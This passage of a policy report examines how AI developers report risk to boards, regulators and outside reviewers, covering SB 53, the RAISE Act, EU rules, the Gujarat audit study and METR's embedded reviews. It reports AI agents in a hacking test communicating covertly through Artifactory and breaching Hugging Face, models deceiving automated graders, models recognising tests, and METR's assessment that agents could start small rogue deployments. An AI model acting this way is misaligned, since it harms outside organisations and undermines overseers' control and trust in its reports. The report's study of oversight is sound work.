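| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Once OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. The longer delay came before OpenAI made that connection. Responders had known since 27 June that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. Yet on 5 and 6 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or why communication between the agents mattered. The responders had information that another part of the company needed to decide whether testing should resume.

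Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so the responders had an innocent explanation for what they saw. The important alert is also easier to pick out after a breach than before one. OpenAI still accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

After OpenAI identified the scope of the problem, its teams reported regularly to executive leadership. OpenAI's account of the initial response doesn't include a date when the company told the board or a regulator. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security, so the date would help show whether that oversight could have affected the response.

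OpenAI also went back over the training of the model that did most of the hacking and counted unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during one training run, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A board that received only the overall rate would not have seen this increase. OpenAI measured it only after the breach, so nobody could have reported it in time.

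In preliminary experiments described in the same report, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its products use. This is good news for customers, but the breach happened in a research environment without those protections, so the figure measures a different risk from the one that had just caused harm.

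OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It is also deciding which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and who may stop a test or coordinate notices to affected companies. The published plan does not list any type of incident that staff must report to the board.

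Another incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to Australia's government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later, compared with one day for Hugging Face. Faster detection would not have removed this delay between learning of the incident and reporting it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its reporting duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

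These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments their framework requires, including the results and how far any outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

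The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that this matters because companies often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, with access to sensitive systems and little outside scrutiny.

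A quarterly summary can easily miss such a period. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it. If a company reports every 13 weeks on fixed dates, a six-week period has about a 46% chance of including a reporting date, and a three-week period has about a 23% chance. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would close this gap.

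Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, and most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

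A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face breach meets this definition or that it doesn't. The agents were in a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking rather than escape. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders about how they had got an answer, but it saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

The deadline would also depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. Such a rule gives a company little reason to discover incidents sooner. If OpenAI discovered this one on 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August. If discovery was on 5 July, when responders found the takeover of Artifactory, the report would have been due on 20 July. If the 27 June alert counted as discovery, the deadline would have passed on 12 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach.

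SB 53 forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

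A less noticed part of the law requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Warnings can then reach the board without relying on every manager in between to pass them on.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours after a developer determines that one has occurred. It also announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

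The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Companies that don't sign it must show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

Signatories to the Code's safety chapter provide more detail than the American laws require. They give the AI Office a report on each model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. They include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see some of the data behind a score. They also describe how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including to develop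 or test other models.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day limit seems relevant to Hugging Face, but a research model that a company never places on the market may fall outside the Act. Delaney and colleagues think the EU rules arguably cover internal use, but note that the Act is not explicit about this.

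| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipients | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and state officials | The AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

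For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. California's fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that expects a favourable statement to help it raise billions, although a public finding that the company misled people could cost it much more.

The White House accord of September 2026 could improve what directors hear, but it is voluntary, so companies have no legal duty to follow it. If a company falsely claims in public to follow the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the claim as deceptive under its existing powers.

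### Which misleading reports the law would catch

Outright lies are the easiest to deal with, because investigators can compare a statement with company records and talk to staff. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to keep unredacted documents and by protecting employees who report dangers.

The law is less clear about a chief executive who misleads the company's own directors, as Toner alleges happened at OpenAI. A prosecutor would have to argue that what the chief executive told the board was a statement by the developer. The directors would probably have to act themselves, by demanding records or dismissing the chief executive, as OpenAI's board tried to do.

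It can be hard to prove that a company broke a commitment it wrote itself. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" hacking ability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

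That dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, not whether the model was dangerous. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 and RAISE make companies follow their plans but set no minimum standard for those plans. Because a vague plan is harder to break than a precise one, the threat of lawsuits gives companies another reason to be vague.

Omitted tests are harder to catch. SB 53 requires developers to summarise the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks. Suppose the law applied to the file company when it published only the best of its four sets of tests. The company would have broken the law if its framework had promised all four, but if the framework mentioned only the published one, the company could argue that it had no duty to publish the others.

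The prosecutor would then have to show that the published result was misleading without the rest. American securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors could sue over a half-truth, but not a pure omission, under one of the main anti-fraud rules. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he says nothing about it to his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. If SB 53 were read similarly, the file company would be safer saying nothing about wrongful deletions than announcing that "our tests show fewer wrongful deletions" when three of the four tests showed more.

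The European Commission has a stronger power to demand documents and information, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response. A company that leaves out three of its four test sets would risk a fine if the Commission had requested all of them. But officials still have to know enough to request them, and the random samples in each model report only help with tests that the company has disclosed.

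True figures that mislead are the hardest case, especially when the company has also misled itself. If OpenAI had published its good results for the sycophantic GPT-4o update before the launch, it would probably have done so in good faith. Sycophancy would also have been unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which concerns events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

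Suppose a developer reports that its model attempts dangerous cyberattacks half as often as before, but leaves out that internal use has grown tenfold. In California, the developer could defend the statement as accurate and reasonable, and a prosecutor would have to show that leaving out the growth in use made it materially misleading. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to describe how it uses the model. That would give officials a reason to consider the attack rate alongside the amount of use, though the Code doesn't require the developer to multiply the two and report the result.

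## What outside review can and cannot correct

An outside reviewer who saw both the attack rate and the growth in internal use could multiply them and publish the result. Whether they would do so depends partly on who chose them and who pays them. The strongest experiment on this question took place among polluting factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. Plants often paid less for an audit than the pollution readings would have cost to take, so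 auditors had probably made up some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with Gujarat's pollution regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The research team assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, whereas the other plants reported paying about 24,000. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

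The team also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors had falsely put pollution below the legal limit in 29% of their readings at these plants. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones. A regulator can recognise this pattern only by looking at many readings together, because any single reading just under the limit could be accurate.

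The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution.

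The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for instance, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat readings.

### What carries over to AI

Rerunning tests is the easiest part of outside review to adopt. Suppose a developer publishes 30 test results, of which five are badly wrong. A reviewer who reruns six of the tests, chosen at random, has about a 70% chance of catching at least one of the wrong results. If the developer chooses the six, the chance could be zero, because the developer could leave out all five.

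Developers could also pay into a central fund and let a third party assign the reviewers. But the Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. Assigning them at random would often give a developer reviewers with the wrong expertise.

Paying reviewers for accuracy is much harder. Two technicians can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their results. There is no similar check on estimates of the chance that a model will sabotage its developer, so nobody can say afterwards which reviewer came closest. Paying for accuracy could still work for forecasts that people can check later, such as how often a model will invent facts in its first month of use.

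Gujarat's plants also had reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. Someone reviewing an AI system who finds something alarming can often do no more than publish it, and only if the agreement with the developer allows that. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

Under the new rules, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on the day. Similarly, an AI model that detects a test could behave better during it, and changing who pays the reviewer does not solve that problem.

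### What a reviewer with access can find

An outside reviewer may see evidence that the developer has not published. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, it received an unredacted version. METR later disclosed that this version contained five passages missing from the public one, and that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

In a larger study published in November 2026, METR examined how quickly Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and read both the public August risk report and a private version. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which someone who had only that report could not have discovered.

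METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times, according to the passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Progress on vaguer tasks may be slower. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

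METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but the public could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but it also suited a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

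METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that some of METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of Anthropic's progress instead of Anthropic's own. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but readers still can't check the reasoning themselves.

Outsiders can also run their own tests, as METR did when it attacked Anthropic's monitor, and they can disagree in public, as METR did over the staff survey. But this disagreement may come late. METR began reviewing the survey and the rest of that chapter on 6 March and sent the finished review to Anthropic on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

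### Who controls publication

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, came from a process designed to give the reviewer more independence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which did not need their approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

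The process covered a fixed period instead of a particular release, so it included models that the public had never used. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

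METR acknowledged that any company could leave the process without explanation at any point before approving its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, saw an unfavourable private report and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR noted this only where it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

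METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Such comparisons would have helped a regulator decide which company to inspect first.

| METR's work | Company's power over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|
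| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Could redact, or veto the whole review | No redactions, and METR published its objections |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Could withhold non-public facts or leave silently, but not veto the report | Some supporting details removed |
| November report on Anthropic | Could redact anything | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Anthropic's veto over the first review was formally the strongest of these powers, but readers lost the least information in that review. One reason may be that Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way. If the company had then blocked it, people would have noticed its absence. Outsiders have no similar way to notice a silent exit. An unused veto may still make a reviewer more cautious, and METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions.

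### What readers learn about the reviewers

METR's openness about its terms is unusual. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Only three gave any details of how the developer had chosen the evaluators, or of the evaluators' contracts or conflicts of interest. Even those details mostly concerned people who provided human scores for comparison, not the main evaluators. Twelve reports mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their backgrounds.

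Outside evaluators were no better than developers at disclosing conflicts. Staufer and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine items. The seven reports by outside organisations averaged about 1.0 overall, compared with about 0.8 for the developers' own. But all seven, including three from METR, scored zero on the item covering selection, payment and conflicts of interest.

Only seven of the 20 reports specified what access and resources the evaluators had, which can change what a result means. Suppose a model has a flaw that a reviewer would take 20 days to find on average, with an equal chance of finding it on any day. A reviewer with three days would find it about 14% of the time, and one with 60 days about 95% of the time. If both reported finding no serious flaw, only the second reviewer's report would be reassuring. None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would stop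 applying, for example after further training.

These scores measure how thoroughly evaluators reported their work, not how well they did it. A careful and impartial team could have scored zero on conflicts of interest because it never thought to say it had none. Governance rules did little to encourage evaluators to include such details. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for information about the integrity of the process, and only two did so for the evaluators' access and resources.

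### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI had used outside testers for years, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described them as a protection against blind spots. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

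Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

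Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system, with the added problem that Accenture could lose other business if it upset Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

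By mid-October, Anthropic had also given employee-level access to a six-person team from METR, which takes no payment for such work. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms.

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
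| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements give less access than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that their scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can, however, ask to speak to employees who are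 not on the list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

As Zvi notes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so an embedded team could do excellent work and have no chance to discover, for example, that a manager had skipped a required review.

Apollo's terms for publishing are better than its terms for talking to staff. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI dropped a test after a bad result. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would not learn what the employee said, but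 they would know where to ask further questions.

By December 2026, both companies had outside teams in place or under contract, but OpenAI's programme was only weeks old. If Apollo's four months started in November, they will end around March 2027.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of reviewers

Large developers can afford outside review. Twenty reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. A small company might not be able to afford the same team. Review also takes time from the developer's own experts. For the November report, two of Anthropic's most knowledgeable researchers on the subject met METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data.

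Outside reviewers have more trouble finding a suitable source of money than finding enough of it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that evaluators need a viable business model. A central fund like Gujarat's would provide one without letting each developer pay its own reviewer.

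Developers also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Monitoring the teams would probably discourage employees with concerns from speaking openly to them. Limiting evaluators to one developer at a time would worsen the shortage of reviewers and prevent the same person from comparing how two companies handle the same problem.

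Some technical methods protect secrets while restricting the review less. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes confidential testing in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". For one confidential biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute. Such methods stop a developer from training a model on the test questions, but they don't help a reviewer who needs to read incident reports or interview staff.

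Even with full access, a small team can't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expected METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

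Random sampling can help reviewers find recurring failures, but it can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 incident records and the reviewers have time to read 100. If 20 of the records show the same kind of failure, a random sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If a very serious failure appears in only one record, the chance of including it is 10%. To find failures that rare, a small team needs tips from employees or some other way to decide where to look.

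Sampling also works only if the reviewers have the complete set of records. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to Reuters, they needed six days over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps. A less persistent team might have based its conclusions on the incomplete set.

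### Reviewers who need permission

METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the breach and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents when they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Access can put the same pressure on unpaid reviewers that fees created in Gujarat.

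The risk of losing access can influence even a reviewer who cares only about the public interest, without any threat from the developer. Suppose that publishing an unflattering claim adds a 10% chance that the developer never invites the reviewer back, and that future access would let the reviewer expose five equally important problems. On average, publishing the claim would then mean exposing half a problem fewer in future. The claim is still worth publishing if it is as important as one of those problems, but not if it is less than half as important.

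Employees may feel a similar pressure. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, CNBC reported. If employees do become more cautious, embedded reviewers will learn less, even if the reviewers' contracts stay the same.

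METR's record shows that a reviewer who depends on developers' goodwill can still publish unwelcome findings. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and months later Anthropic gave it more access. In its November report, METR concluded that Anthropic had publicly understated how fast its research was accelerating. Developers gain credibility from a critical reviewer, which gives them some reason to keep inviting one. But this record comes mainly from companies that chose to take part, and a developer with more to hide could decline.

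Someone other than management may have the power to request a review but not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but Zvi notes that it had not.

A government could make review depend less on developers' goodwill by requiring them to admit reviewers they did not choose. It could also read evidence that is too sensitive to publish. Zvi suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report on Anthropic. If officials kept the details confidential, they could check METR's reasoning without giving Anthropic's competitors the road map that McCandlish feared.

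## Reporting practices that guard against selective optimism

A board or regulator that cannot put reviewers inside a company can still set rules for what the company's reports contain. Good rules make it harder for the company to report only favourable results, and help readers notice when it has. A determined developer can evade any single rule, so the rules work best together.

### Deciding in advance what would count as bad news

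Before running a test, the developer writes down what result it expects and what result would change its conclusion, and gives a dated copy to an outsider. Otherwise it can see a disappointing score and then decide that the score is acceptable. Anthropic had set a threshold for its research tasks, so when Opus 4.6 scored above it, the company could not treat that test as reassuring. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are similarly informative because the team registered them before looking at the outcomes.

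Some of the best evidence that committing to a measure in advance changes what people report comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, US government-funded trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Researchers had registered all the later trials in a public database before publication, and had to name their main outcome in advance. None of the earlier trials was registered this way, and seven of the earlier papers never specified a main outcome.

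Registration could matter this much because a large trial measures many outcomes. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, 48% to 56% of the later trials could have reported a benefit, close to the 57% of earlier trials that did.

Kaplan and Irvin warn that their study cannot establish cause. They think tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, and the funder had become more involved in running trials.

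Some psychology journals offer registered reports, for which they review a study's plan and decide on publication before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. They consider it plausible that selective publication or inflated false positives affect registered reports less. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier ideas, in which case bias would explain only part of the difference.

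The lesson is weaker for AI testing, which differs from both fields in two ways. A heart trial takes years, but a developer can run many AI tests in an afternoon and then register one whose result it already knows as though it were new. A small drug trial also tends to find no effect, which disappoints its sponsor, whereas an AI developer hopes a safety test will find nothing. A developer could therefore register a weak test in advance and be almost certain of a favourable result.

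A safety commitment has to specify the size and difficulty of the test as well as the pass mark. Kaur argues that a laboratory can calculate before testing what it could justifiably claim from a clean result.

Writing the criteria in advance takes some senior staff time and leaves less room for judgement later. A developer can still try several tests in private and register the one its model passes most easily, or use words such as "severe" and decide afterwards what they mean.

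### Listing every test, including the abandoned ones

The developer lists every test it planned or started, with the date, model version and result, and explains why it stopped any test early. An overseer can then see whether a published success was the only test or the best of twenty.

The list of tests should include abandoned ones, because a team can give up on a test when the early results look bad. Suppose a model fails 1% of tasks, and the developer abandons any 200-task test in which the model fails one of the first 50. The completed tests will show an average failure rate of only 0.75%.

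Software can record most of this automatically, so the main drawback is length. Developers test many intermediate versions of a model, so a complete list could contain thousands of entries. An overseer may need only the totals for each test, with the full list available on request.

The easiest way to cheat is to call an unwelcome test a pilot or a debugging run and leave it out of the report. Developers could make this harder by keeping test records in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later. OpenAI has recommended that developers store transcripts of agents' work this way, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

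### Upper bounds, exposure and severity

The developer should report each observed failure rate alongside the highest rate that the test cannot rule out. After n tests without a failure, that upper limit is about 3/n. Three failures in 3,000 independent tests give an observed rate of 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 390.

An upper confidence bound on the failure rate is easy to calculate and prevents readers from mistaking a small test for a thorough one. It also gives developers a reason to run larger tests. However, developers can make the bound look better by counting rewordings of one prompt as independent tests, or by using 80% confidence instead of 95%, which nearly halves the bound when a test finds no failures.

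Expected harm depends on exposure and severity as well as the failure rate, so a report should cover all three. It should give the number of tasks, how many the model did without human approval, which systems it could reach, and separate failure rates for high-stakes work. Companies may regard usage figures as trade secrets, but an overseer can learn much of what matters from a ratio, such as "five times last quarter".

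A company can manipulate its reports through its choice of unit. If customers move from 10,000 tasks of 20 actions each to 50,000 tasks of 200 actions each, tasks grow fivefold but actions grow fiftyfold. If each action is a chance to do damage, a company that reports only tasks makes the growth in exposure look ten times smaller than it is.

### Elicitation effort and evaluation awareness

A low score on a test of dangerous ability means little without an account of how hard the testers tried to draw that ability out. The developer should record the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the tools and number of attempts the model had, and what the testers did to raise its score. For tests of behaviour, it should also record how often the model showed signs of recognising the test and how testers looked for those signs.

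Good elicitation is one of the more time-consuming practices, because it can take experts weeks. It is also easy to fake. A developer can truthfully report 500 hours of work on a poor set of prompts, so a reviewer needs to see some of the prompts or have another team try to beat the score.

OpenAI's recommendations, as The Indian Express describes them, include tracking evaluation awareness, meaning whether models recognise tests, and setting thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold gives staff a reason to lower the measured rate, which they could do by training a model not to mention its suspicions. Developers should therefore report stated awareness and internal signs of awareness separately. Overseers should worry if stated awareness falls but the internal signs do not.

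### Incidents and near misses

Real use can reveal failures that no test covered, as OpenAI found with its long-running model in July 2026. An incident log should give the date, what happened, how staff found out, and which test should have caught it. Delaney and colleagues want developers to set a low bar for including an event, so that overseers see possible warning signs as well as confirmed misbehaviour.

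The number of incidents a company reports depends heavily on how carefully it looks for them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity broadly and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Without that review, OpenAI might have reported far fewer incidents even if its agents had behaved in exactly the same way.

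An incident log needs to include the share of activity the company monitored. Suppose monitors covered 20% of sessions last quarter and found 4 incidents, then covered 80% this quarter and found 12. If the monitored sessions were typical, the estimated total number of incidents fell from 20 to 15, even though the reported number tripled.

Investigating small incidents takes time, and a written record of them can help people sue the company. A company that wants a short incident log can monitor less, or classify an event as normal behaviour for that kind of test.

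### Unmeasured hazards and dissent

A report should list known hazards that nobody has measured, along with the reason each has no test and the name of someone responsible for it. Before OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update, such a list would have brought sycophancy to the attention of the people deciding on the launch.

Delaney and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight unless the company explains why it left something out. They give METR's assessment of GPT-5 as a good example. METR stated that it thought certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model was too limited as an agent.

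The list of gaps takes very little effort to write, but lawyers may dislike it because it shows what the company knew. A cautious company could respond by listing every conceivable hazard, which would hide the serious ones. Asking for the five most important gaps, ranked by importance, would prevent this.

Staff often disagree about which gaps matter, and the overseer should hear about those disagreements too. Delaney and colleagues want each report to include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, a practice they say is common in nuclear and aviation safety.

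Managers who summarise a disagreement can choose a weak objection and answer it well. A safer practice is to let dissenters write their own paragraph, anonymously if they wish, and to record how many people held each view. This may slow decisions, and some staff will still stay silent if they expect to suffer for speaking up.

### Restating old figures

When a company changes how it measures a risk, it should apply the new method to earlier periods and show both sets of figures. If JPMorgan had done this in April 2012, its investors would have seen that a new VaR model had roughly halved the reported risk of its Chief Investment Office.

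For AI, restating old figures usually means running an old model on the new test. This takes computing time and may be impossible if the company has retired the model. A company might also restate figures only when that makes the trend look better. A fixed rule, such as reporting old and new methods side by side for a year after every change, would remove that choice.

New information can call for restating earlier reports even if the method stays the same, as when Anthropic discovered broken filters on its contractor platforms.

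### STREAM

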